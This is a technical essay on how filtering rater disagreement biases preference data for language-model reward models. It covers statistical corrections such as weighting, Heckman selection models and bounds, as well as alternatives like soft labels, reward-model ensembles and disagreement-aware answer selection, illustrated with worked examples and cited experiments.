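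*Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses "doubly robust" to mean protection against a different problem. Its method works if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. Its weights use the probability that the reference policy would write a given response, not the probability that a filter would keep a judgement of it. If a filter has removed votes for B, the method treats the remaining votes as representative.

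### A test with reward models

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, tested several corrections on reward models that learn from signals such as whether a user copies a response. A copy suggests approval, but a user who doesn't copy may have disliked the response or may have had no use for a copy. They took three datasets with known ratings, reduced each rating to a yes or no, and simulated which approving users would act on their approval. The chance of acting depended on the true rating, so the labels were missing not at random.

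The table shows R², the share of variation in the true labels that each reward model explained on an untouched test set. The uncorrected method treats every response that nobody copied as disliked.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| Doubly robust | 0.103 | 0.231 | 0.501 |
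| Stabilised doubly robust | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| ImplicitRM, the paper's own method | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

The two standard corrections did worse than no correction in three of their six results. This is a reason not to apply them unmodified, though they were at a disadvantage because they also treated a missing copy as a dislike. ImplicitRM instead estimates, for each response, the chance that the user approved and the chance that an approving user would act. It then divides the responses without a copy among the possible explanations. Policies trained with its reward models also scored higher on safety tests. One 7B policy's score on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests, rose from 0.838 to 0.926.

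Wang and colleagues prove that their loss is unbiased if the estimated chances of each explanation are correct, but no one can tell from copies alone whether those estimates are correct. For example, if 30% of users copy a certain kind of response, perhaps 60% liked it and half of those copied it, or 30% liked it and all of them copied it. The good results must therefore depend partly on something else, such as what the pretrained model had already learned about good answers or how the simulation assigned the copies.

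Filtering is easier to correct for in one respect, because a developer who keeps a log knows which judgements are missing. But each response in this experiment has one true label, so the results don't show whether any of the methods would recover a 70 to 30 split in judgements.

### Heckman's correction

Some corrections are designed for data that are missing not at random, and the best known comes from economics. Economists observe the wages of women who have jobs, but not the wages that other women would earn. Heckman (1977), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, a working paper that appeared in *Econometrica* in 1979, showed how to model the wage and the decision to work together. For preference data, the two equations would be:

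- **Outcome:** Y* = xβ + ε, where Y* is how strongly a rater leans towards response A and x describes the pair.
- **Selection:** S* = wγ + u, where w describes whatever affects survival, and the filter keeps the judgement if S* is above 0.

The error terms ε and u stand for everything the developer hasn't recorded. Heckman assumed that they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is zero, the judgements are missing at random. If it is positive, raters who lean towards A more than the text would predict are also more likely to have their judgements kept. Among the kept judgements, the average is then

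E(Y* | kept) = xβ + ρσ λ(wγ), where λ(z) = φ(z) / Φ(z).

σ is the standard deviation of ε, and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. The function λ is called the inverse Mills ratio. It is 0.20 for a judgement with a 90% chance of survival, 0.80 at 50% and 1.75 at 10%, so the correction is largest for judgements that were unlikely to survive.

An ordinary regression on the kept data leaves out the λ term, and Heckman's method puts it back:

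1. Fit a probit model, which uses Φ to turn a score into a probability, to predict which judgements survive. This requires the features of the dropped cases as well as the kept ones, so it is impossible if the developer has deleted them.
2. Calculate λ for each kept judgement, and include it in the outcome regression as an extra variable. Its coefficient estimates ρσ.

#### Binary labels

This two-step method suits an outcome on a continuous scale. *A Robust Classifier Under Missing-Not-At-Random Sample Selection Bias* (2023) explains that the inverse Mills ratio is not the right correction for non-linear models, which include the Bradley–Terry model. With binary labels, statisticians usually fit both equations at once, using a bivariate probit model:

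- P(kept, prefers A) = Φ₂(xβ, wγ; ρ)
- P(kept, prefers B) = Φ(wγ) − Φ₂(xβ, wγ; ρ)
- P(dropped) = 1 − Φ(wγ)

Φ₂ is the joint cumulative distribution of two standard normal variables with correlation ρ. The normal curve replaces the Bradley–Terry model's logistic curve, which has a similar shape. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces xβ and wγ with flexible learned functions and approximates the probabilities by random sampling. A reward model could in principle serve as the function that replaces xβ.

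#### Why the method needs an instrument

Suppose a filter keeps half of the judgements on a pair, and 84% of those favour A. The bivariate probit fits this result perfectly if 84% of people favour A and ρ is zero, but also if 70% do and ρ is 0.5.

To choose between them, the developer needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether a judgement survives the filter but not which option it favours (the exclusion restriction). The developer could create one by applying a looser filter to a random half of such pairs. If that filter kept 90% of the judgements, the share for A in that half would stay at 84% under the first explanation and fall to 74% under the second.

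Without an instrument, the correction can separate preference from survival only through the exact curvature of λ. This separation is fragile because λ is nearly linear over much of its range. *On Prediction Feature Assignment in the Heckman Selection Model* (2023) warns that using the same features in both equations can make λ nearly redundant with them, which makes the estimates unstable.

With an agreement filter, the number of raters is a good candidate if the developer assigns it at random. Adding raters makes unanimity less likely without changing anyone's opinion. In the care-home case, two raters agree 58% of the time, and 84% of the surviving labels favour A. Three raters agree 37% of the time, and 93% of the surviving labels favour A. Since the developer chose the number of raters at random, the rise from 84% to 93% can only come from the filter.

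#### When the errors are not normal

The correction can be wrong even with a valid instrument. Fitting the bivariate probit to the two-rater and three-rater results gives an estimate of about 61% for the true share, which is closer to the actual 70% than either filtered figure but still 9 points below it. The estimate is too low because the model assumes normal errors, and a unanimity rule doesn't produce the pattern of survival that this assumption implies.

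Here the developer can get a better estimate from the unanimity rule itself. Keeping only pairs on which all n raters agree raises the true odds to the nth power, so dividing the three-rater odds, 12.70, by the two-rater odds, 5.44, gives the true odds, 2.33, or a probability of 70%. This requires independent raters from the same population, but doesn't assume normal errors. The developer could also give some pairs a single rater. A single rater is always unanimous, so the filter keeps all of these pairs and no correction is needed.

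With survey data, nobody knows the rule people follow when they refuse to answer, so researchers have to rely on assumptions about the errors. *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation* calls joint normality a strong assumption that is hard to test. *Locally robust semiparametric estimation of sample selection models without exclusion restrictions* (2024) avoids both normality and the need for an instrument, but has to restrict the form of the selection equation instead.

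#### How well it works for surveys

*Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design* (McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen, 2018) estimated HIV rates in a rural part of South Africa, where only 45% of the women contacted in 2010 agreed to a test. Its instruments were the identity of the interviewer and a food voucher that some households received. The voucher was not strictly randomised, but it raised participation, and the households that received it were otherwise similar to the others after adjusting for the month of interview.

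| Method | Estimated HIV rate among women |
|---|---|
| Tested women only | 27% |
| Filling in missing results from recorded characteristics | 28% |
| Heckman-type model, normal errors | 33% to 35%, depending on the instrument |
| Heckman-type model, other error distributions | 37% to 39%, depending on the instrument |
| No assumptions about the untested women | 12% to 68% |

All the Heckman-type estimates are well above the uncorrected one, which suggests that women with HIV were less likely to take the test. But changing the assumed distribution moved the estimate by up to 6 points. For men, the estimates ranged from 20% to 33%, with wide margins of error.

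Clark and Houle (2014), in *Validation, Replication, and Sensitivity Testing of Heckman-Type Selection Models*, applied similar corrections to five national surveys. The correction raised the estimated HIV rate from 12.3% to 20.1% for Zambian men, but only from 14.8% to 15.1% for Zimbabwean men. Lesotho provided a rough check. Participation rose considerably between its two surveys while the measured rates hardly changed, which suggests that refusals had caused little bias in the earlier survey. The model's correction for that survey was also tiny. In the later survey, so few people were missing that the model was difficult to fit.

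### Bounds on the missing votes

Even without a model of the filter, the kept votes can be used to calculate bounds on the true vote share. Suppose each pair on some question has one vote, for either A or B. The filter keeps 70% of the pairs, and 90% of the kept votes are for A, which is 63% of all votes. A's true share is then between 63%, if every dropped vote was for B, and 93%, if every dropped vote was for A.

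The range is always as wide as the share of data the filter dropped, here 30 points, and more data of the same kind won't narrow it. A range of 63% to 93% is enough to identify the majority's choice, but it is very loose for training because the corresponding reward gap could be anywhere from 0.53 to 2.59.

An assumption about the dropped votes narrows the range:

| Assumption about the dropped votes | Share of them for A | Overall share for A |
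|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 100% | 63% to 93% |
| They favour A no more than the kept votes do | 0% to 90% | 63% to 90% |
| They also favour A by a majority | 50% to 90% | 78% to 90% |
| They split no more unevenly than 70 to 30 | 30% to 70% | 72% to 84% |
| A random audit of 100 finds 55 for A | 45% to 65% | 77% to 82% |

The audit narrows the estimate of the overall share more than any of the assumptions do. Its 10-point margin of error applies to only 30% of the votes, so it adds 3 points of uncertainty to that share.

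In other cases, assuming only the direction of the bias can help a lot. Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023), in *Partial identification for discrete data with nonignorable missing outcomes*, give an example in which almost half of the outcomes are missing and the true rate is 63%. A valid instrument only narrows the possible range to between 24% and 68%. If the researcher also knows that the outcome is more common among the missing cases, the lower limit rises to 47%. Developers can usually defend such an assumption for an agreement filter, which removes minority votes disproportionately, but not for a filter on strength of preference, which may favour whichever side feels more strongly.

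#### How strong would the bias have to be?

Sensitivity analysis measures how biased the filter would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The odds for A among the kept votes are the true odds multiplied by k, the survival rate of votes for A divided by that of votes for B. If 90% of the kept votes are for A, the kept odds are 9, and the true share for A is 90% if k is 1, 82% if k is 2, and 75% if k is 3. A claim that at least 80% of people prefer A therefore fails if k is above 2.25. For comparison, k is 5.4 for the care-home pair under three-rater unanimity.

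Recommender researchers build a similar calculation into training. In a method that Zhang and colleagues describe, the developer estimates each rating's survival probability p̂ and assumes that the true weight 1/p lies between

1 + (1/p̂ − 1)/Γ and 1 + (1/p̂ − 1) × Γ.

Γ is the largest hidden bias the developer wants to guard against. With p̂ at 0.7 and Γ at 2, the weight could be anything from 1.21 to 1.86. Training then minimises the loss under the weights in that range that make it largest. As *PUID* (2026) notes, this protects only against hidden bias within the chosen limit. Γ can't be estimated from the data, so the developer has to set it by judging the filter. Developers of preference data can do this better than most, because they can see from a log or an audit how differently the filter treats the two sides.

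### Does weighting bring back the noise?

The developer filtered the data to remove bad labels, but weighting restores their influence along with that of the good ones. A random click with a weight of 5 counts as five random clicks. On average, the weighted data contain the same share of errors as the unfiltered data, so the developer loses the benefit that Gao, Alon and Metzler measured when they removed error-prone pairs. Ghafouri and colleagues object, more fundamentally, that researchers keep refining how they process human feedback without first checking whether it contains preferences. Weighting cannot recover a minority view from a rater who had no opinion.

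One reply is to correct for the errors and the missing data together. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, do this for recommender systems. Let a be the chance that someone who prefers A is recorded as preferring B, and b the chance of the opposite mistake. Then

recorded share for A = (1 − a − b) × true share + b.

If both chances are 10%, a true share of 70% appears as 66%, and solving the equation recovers the 70%. For training, the method replaces the loss on a label for A with

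[(1 − b) × ℓ(A) − a × ℓ(B)] / (1 − a − b),

which equals the error-free loss on average. It treats labels for B in the same way, and then applies inverse probability weights or a doubly robust correction.

To estimate a and b, Li and colleagues assume that the data include some cases that everyone truly likes and some that nobody likes. Any disagreement on those cases must then be error. In preference data, the equivalent would be a set of pairs with an obvious winner.

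The method also assumes that error rates are the same for every case, but raters of preference data make more mistakes on close or difficult pairs. If the obvious pairs show a 5% error rate in each direction, and 30% of raters carelessly approve "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the corrected estimate would be that 28% of people truly prefer that answer. Estimating errors this way also reduces precision. With 10% errors in each direction, the 7,600 weighted pairs would give about as much precision as 2,900 equally weighted, error-free pairs, down from 4,500.

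A simpler approach is to check the sampled pairs before weighting them. The developer in the first example has to examine only 600 uncertain pairs rather than 3,000, which is few enough to ask the same raters again or bring in an expert. If a rater withdraws a vote on a second look, the vote was an error, and if the rater repeats it, that is some evidence of a real preference. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend something close to this: building such checks into preference datasets and separating cases where people differ from cases where they have no preference.

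The checks can themselves introduce bias, because less consistent raters in the PluriHarms data also tended to judge prompts as less harmful. The developer should therefore record which side each withdrawn vote took, and correct individual votes instead of removing every rater who ever changes their mind.

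## What can be done with uncertain data instead of dropping it?

Statistical correction is meant to recover votes that a filter has removed. A developer who still has the uncertain pairs can either keep them and change how the model learns from them, or leave training unchanged and handle disagreement when the model chooses an answer.

### Training on the share of votes

The smallest change is to train on a soft label, which is the share of raters who preferred each response. Let q be the share for response A and d the reward gap between A and B. With a majority label for A, the loss is −ln σ(d). With a soft label it is

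−[q ln σ(d) + (1 − q) ln σ(−d)].

For the care-home pair, with q at 0.7, this equals the majority-label loss plus 0.3d, so the loss now includes a penalty that grows with the gap.

| Reward gap | Predicted share for A | Loss with majority label | Loss with soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 2.54 | 93% | 0.08 | 0.84 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.01 | 1.51 |

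The majority-label loss keeps falling as the gap grows, but the soft-label loss is lowest when the model predicts 70%. DPO can use the same formula with its own reward gap as d.

Training on each vote as a separate example gives the same average loss as training on the vote shares, so a developer who never merges the votes is already using soft labels in effect. The two methods may still give different results. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compared them on photographs that many people had labelled, and found that cycling through the individual votes worked better when each image had only a few votes. With the full set of votes, the two did equally well.

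The main obstacle is that most preference data has one rater per pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) treats a soft label as an estimate of the true share, which can come from averaged votes or a scoring model. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists three ways to get one from a language-model judge: ask it repeatedly, ask for a numerical score, or read the probability it gives to each verdict. All three describe the judge's uncertainty, which can differ a lot from the public's. A single rater's strength of preference is no substitute either, and *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* cautions that its audit of HelpSteer3 doesn't show that strength ratings can serve as probabilities.

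*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) kept the single human label and added simulated disagreement. A Llama 3 model voted ten times on each pair, and a margin m based on those votes was subtracted from the reward gap inside the loss. The margin is 1 if the votes are unanimous and 0 if they split evenly, so training favors a wider reward gap on pairs that look uncontroversial. On 106 test pairs whose prompts had several good answers, the reward model's correlation with human estimates of public preference rose from 0.572 to 0.626. The correlation barely changed on the 44 pairs with one correct answer.

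That is a small gain on a small test, and the margin isn't designed to make the model's prediction match the true share. If the simulated votes on the care-home pair split 7 to 3, m is 0.4, and training on single human labels that split the same way would lead the model to predict about 74% for A rather than 70%. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that synthetic raters may misrepresent people and that their method doesn't resolve how to treat minorities fairly.

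Even accurate soft labels can't distinguish indifference from conflict, and they also preserve raters' mistakes. If 30% of raters carelessly approve "Sydney" as the capital of Australia, the model learns to be only 70% sure of Canberra.

### Predicting a spread as well as a mean

A reward model can represent indifference and conflict differently if it predicts how much opinions of each response vary, as Zhang and colleagues' distributional model did. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a problem with learning this from pairs alone. Suppose opinions of a response follow a normal distribution with mean r and standard deviation s. Then

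P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves this probability unchanged, and so does adding a constant to every mean. For the care-home pair, a difference in means of 0.74 with both standard deviations at 1 predicts 70%, but so does a difference of 7.4 with both at 10. No number of pairwise votes can settle the overall scale. For a single pair the ambiguity is worse, because one share has to determine two means and two spreads.

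Their remedy is to add anchors, which are labels on individual responses. Each response gets two yes-or-no labels, for whether its quality exceeds a low threshold τ₁ and a high threshold τ₂. In effect, it is bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the chances of passing the two thresholds, and z₁ and z₂ are the corresponding points on the normal curve, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = τ₁ + s z₁.

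With thresholds of −1 and 1, a response that 84% of people place above the low threshold and 16% above the high one has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2. Training minimises the soft-label loss on the pairs plus a weighted loss on the anchors.

Fang and colleagues tested the method on four datasets with several judgements per pair. Humans made the judgements in three of the datasets, and ten reward models made them in the fourth, PersonalLLM. The table gives the accuracy of reward models built on Llama 3.2 1B, first on RewardBench and then on PPE-P, a benchmark of human preferences. The last column gives ranges because the team obtained anchors from three models.

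| Training data and benchmark | Majority labels | Soft labels | Spread, no anchors | Spread, two anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, RewardBench | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 55.6–67.0% |
| MultiPref, PPE-P | 56.2% | 55.6% | 56.8% | 55.7–56.8% |
| HelpSteer2, RewardBench | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | 72.7–74.9% |
| HelpSteer2, PPE-P | 57.4% | 57.3% | 56.3% | 56.7–57.4% |
| HelpSteer3, RewardBench | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 70.0–71.6% |
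| HelpSteer3, PPE-P | 59.0% | 59.0% | 58.0% | 58.3–60.2% |
| PersonalLLM, RewardBench | 68.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 70.3–71.7% |
| PersonalLLM, PPE-P | 58.5% | 57.5% | 57.8% | 58.2–58.8% |

Soft labels don't reliably improve accuracy over majority labels here, but they reduce overconfidence. On PPE-P, they lowered the cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes, from 1.23 to 0.76 for PersonalLLM, from 1.00 to 0.88 for HelpSteer3 and from 0.89 to 0.70 for MultiPref. They made no difference for HelpSteer2. These scores are still poor, since a model that answered 50% every time would get 0.69.

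Anchors clearly help on RewardBench but help very little on human preferences. The larger gains may also come simply from learning from a much stronger model, rather than from better estimates of disagreement. One source of anchors was a Skywork reward model that scores 93.1% on RewardBench by itself, far above any model in the table, and the Bradley–Terry models that the anchored models beat did not learn from it. A fair test would give a Bradley–Terry model the same bad, normal or good labels.

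The anchors also don't meet a condition of the proof, which needs labels that vary between people as opinions do. In a simulation with such labels, the method recovered both the means and the spreads. On the real datasets, one reward model or one language-model judge scored each response once, and the team set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles. These labels contain no information about how much people differ over a response. The team showed that the predicted spread became less correlated with the predicted mean, but not that it is larger where people disagree. When preparing the data, they also discarded every pair with an exact 50–50 split. With four raters who each choose A or B, this would remove 26% of pairs like the care-home one and raise the share for A among the remaining votes from 70% to 77%.

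A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't represent two groups of people who disagree. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) predicts a probability for every rating on a scale, which allows one peak at 2 and another at 9. But pairwise votes alone can't determine this shape any better than they can determine the spread of a normal distribution, and the paper's main tests measure accuracy, not whether the peaks match real groups.

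### Several reward models in place of one

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) represents a split in opinion with a set of reward models whose rankings differ in the same proportions as people's. With ten equally weighted models, seven should rank A above B on the care-home pair and three should do the reverse. The developer then trains one policy on each reward model. The resulting system can show users several answers, pick the policy that suits a stated preference, or draw a policy at random so that answers vary as opinions do.

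The method requires the share of votes on each pair, but not who cast them. The number of reward models needed to reach an average squared error of ε grows only in proportion to 1/ε, regardless of population size. The models are trained one at a time, each to reduce the error left by the previous ones.

Without rater identities, though, nobody can recover the real groups. Suppose a second question, about telling a patient a bad prognosis, also splits people 70 to 30. The shares would be identical whether the two minorities were the same people or had nobody in common. One of the reward models could therefore combine views that no person holds together.

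In Halpern and colleagues' experiments, the ensembles matched the raters' shares better than the best possible single reward. That comparison favors ensembles because it counts only which response a reward ranks higher. A single Bradley–Terry model that correctly predicted that 70% of raters prefer a response would count as predicting 100%. The stronger argument for an ensemble is that each policy can present a coherent position. However, a developer has to train, store and check several policies, including any that take a view most people find objectionable. Halpern and colleagues prove that the developer can remove the most extreme reward models with a limited loss of accuracy, but somebody still has to choose the cutoff.

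### Keeping what a general model gets wrong

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* reverses the usual direction of filtering. It keeps a group's vote only if a general reward model gives that choice a probability below a threshold τ. A second step multiplies the loss on each pair by

min(exp((r(chosen) − r(rejected)) / β), 1),

using the general model's rewards. With β at 1, a vote for B on the care-home pair gets a weight of 0.43 if the general model predicts 70% for A, and a weight of 0.05 if it predicts 95%. The filter therefore selects disagreements, and the weights then reduce the influence of the strongest ones.

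*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* tested this on PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada. The table shows average accuracy with a small OpenAssistant reward model, both on all of a country's test pairs and on only the pairs where the general model contradicts that country's raters.

| Training method | All test pairs | Pairs the general model gets wrong |
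|---|---|---|
| All of the country's votes | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The filter alone produced a model that did worse than chance overall. The general model was right on about 59% of the test pairs, which implies that the filtered model was right on only about 35% of those pairs. The filtered model had learned to contradict the general model even where the country's raters agreed with the general model.

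Selecting disagreements can make a cultural difference appear where none exists. Suppose Chileans split 70 to 30 in favour of A, as everyone else does. With τ at 0.5, the filter keeps only the votes for B, so Chile appears to prefer B unanimously. The weights have the opposite effect when used alone. They leave votes for A unchanged and count votes for B less, which raises A's share from 70% to 84%. This is consistent with the drop from 27.4% to 18.2% in the last column.

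Combining the two steps lets the biases partly offset each other, but they may not cancel. The best threshold was 0.7, so the tuned version also keeps some pairs on which the general model mildly agrees with the country. The researchers chose this threshold using the test pairs themselves, so the tuned version's 1.3-point gain over training on every vote is probably a little inflated. With a larger Tülu 3 model, the tuned version did worse than training on every vote (61.8% against 62.9%).

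Unlike most studies of filtering, the experiment includes a random subset of equal size as a control. With the same weights, the random subset scored 60.3% and the selected subset 63.7%, so the choice of pairs mattered as well as their number. On GlobalOpinionQA, a set of international survey questions, the match with national opinion rose from 83.0 to 89.7 out of 100, averaged over four countries. These were countries where the method had already worked best, and Australia's score still fell slightly.

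Some of the strongest disagreements were plainly bad data, such as one in which an answer about slicing a cheesecake trailed off into computer code. The paper also cautions that a country isn't a single culture and that all the PRISM data it used was in English.

### Choosing the answer that fewest people dislike

Developers can also leave training alone and take disagreement into account when the model answers. In *DARC* (2026), Zou, Chen and colleagues have a model write several candidate responses and score each one by

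V = −(1/β) ln E[exp(−βR)],

where R is the satisfaction of a randomly chosen person. For small β, this is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance. One version of the method finds every candidate whose V is close to the best and picks the one with the least disagreement.

Suppose 70% of people rate the answer honouring the parent's wish 9 out of 10 and the rest rate it 3. Its mean rating is 7.2, but with β at 1 its V is only 4.2, so an answer that sets out both sides and gets a 5 from everyone would beat it. If just 5% of people rated the first answer 3 and everyone else rated it 9, its V would still be only about 5.9.

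So the rule does favour consensus, though of a different kind from majority rule. It protects minorities by letting a small group block an answer it finds intolerable. But it also gives the answer arguing for the move a V of 3.4, the lowest of the three, so the minority never gets the answer it prefers. In practice everyone gets the answer that nobody minds, which may be right for a public information service but unhelpful to someone who has asked for advice.

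The human ratings give little sign that the method sacrifices average satisfaction for safety. On the 20% of MT-Bench prompts with the most disagreement, its choices had an average rating of 8.34, compared with 7.62 for the usual choices, and the standard deviation between raters was 0.65 instead of 1.00. These ratings came from people whose scores the method had not used. A rule that gives up some average satisfaction shouldn't normally raise the average by this much. Presumably many of the disputed responses were also worse than their scores had suggested, which is plausible for MT-Bench's writing, reasoning and coding tasks. The result is weaker evidence about moral questions, where both disputed answers may be good.

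Few developers can collect several human ratings for every candidate response, so Zou and colleagues also estimate disagreement by rewording a response and measuring how much a reward model's score changes. The estimate had a correlation of 0.65 with human disagreement, or 0.41 after controlling for length and average reward, and added at most about 3% to response time. Where the estimate was wrong, the score had often changed because of surface wording, so the method can also steer away from an unusual style that no one objects to.

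### Matching the distribution of opinion

A developer could instead train a model to reproduce the range of answers people give. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a 1,506-question version of OpinionQA to match its probabilities for the answer letters to the shares of Americans who chose each answer. On held-out questions, the average distance between the two fell from 0.22 to 0.13. Flattening or sharpening all the original model's probabilities by one common factor reduced the distance only to 0.17.

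Jo also trained separate models on topics such as religion, politics and gender, and training on one topic improved the match on nearly every other. The largest gains were between related topics, for example from politics to trust in institutions. If this holds for preference data, a filter that removes one contested topic may do less damage as long as the data still includes related disputes.

But Jo saw no discernible difference after training in the model's free-form answers to prompts on topics including the death penalty and universal healthcare. A model could therefore match survey answers on assisted dying and still argue only one side in conversation. The trained model's accuracy on general-knowledge tests also fell in most subjects.

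Training on short written answers from the game show *Family Feud* modestly improved the model's match with the survey answers and its general knowledge. But the model cut off about a third of its short stories and told jokes without their punchlines, probably because it had learned to stop after a few words. Both experiments used one small model, so larger models may behave differently.

### Choosing a treatment by cause

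None of these methods suits every uncertain pair. Soft labels suit the care-home question but not the one about the capital of Australia, so the developer needs some evidence about why each vote split.

| Cause | Evidence for it | Treatment | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The rater changes the vote on a second look, or an expert finds one answer wrong | Correct the label, or drop it | Repeat judgements and experts' time |
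| Vague prompt | Raters report different readings | State the intended reading and collect new votes | New prompts and votes, and fewer realistic prompts |
| Too little data | Reward models disagree, and new labels bring them together | Label more pairs of that kind | More labels, and an ensemble to find the gaps |
| Different values | The split survives a second look, a shared reading and more raters | Train on the shares or on several reward models | Many raters per pair, and harder evaluation |

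Each way of handling uncertain data can introduce its own bias. If three raters judge each pair, asking all of them again about 1,000 pairs they disagreed on takes 3,000 judgements. Asking only the outvoted rater takes 1,000, but then only minority votes can be withdrawn. Avoiding this bias requires asking raters on both sides again.

If every vague prompt were clarified, the model also wouldn't learn to handle the vague prompts that real users will keep writing. It makes sense to keep some of the originals and reward responses that ask what the user meant. For gaps in the model's knowledge, AERO already sends a labeller the prompts on which its reward models disagree. The developer can stop collecting labels once those models agree, even if they agree on a 70 to 30 split.

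Representing a split is the most demanding option. If only ten raters judge a pair on which opinion divides 70 to 30, the estimated shares have a margin of error of about 28 percentage points, so they are reliable only when averaged over many similar pairs. Once the shares are accurate, the developer must still decide whether the policy should answer in proportion to them, set out both positions, or follow the user's own values.

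In practice the developer also decides which cause applies, usually by writing the instructions for annotators. But different people are better placed to judge different causes. Raters can say whether they misclicked, whoever wrote the prompt can say what it meant, and an expert can settle a question of fact. Deciding whether a disagreement reflects legitimate values is harder to delegate, because a majority may regard the minority's view as a mistake. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats labelling as a kind of election in which annotators vote and somebody chooses the rule for combining their votes. On that view, the people who would be outvoted should have a say in how votes are combined, including when a vote counts as an error.

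Some of these classifications will be wrong. Even Zhang and colleagues' coders agreed only moderately about the causes of disagreement. If the developer mistakes an error for a difference in values, the model becomes needlessly unsure of a fact, which an accuracy test can reveal. Treating a difference in values as an error removes the minority's votes, a loss that ordinary benchmarks will rarely show. So outside questions of fact, the developer should drop a vote only with positive evidence that it was a mistake, and should store the original votes in case the classification turns out to be wrong.
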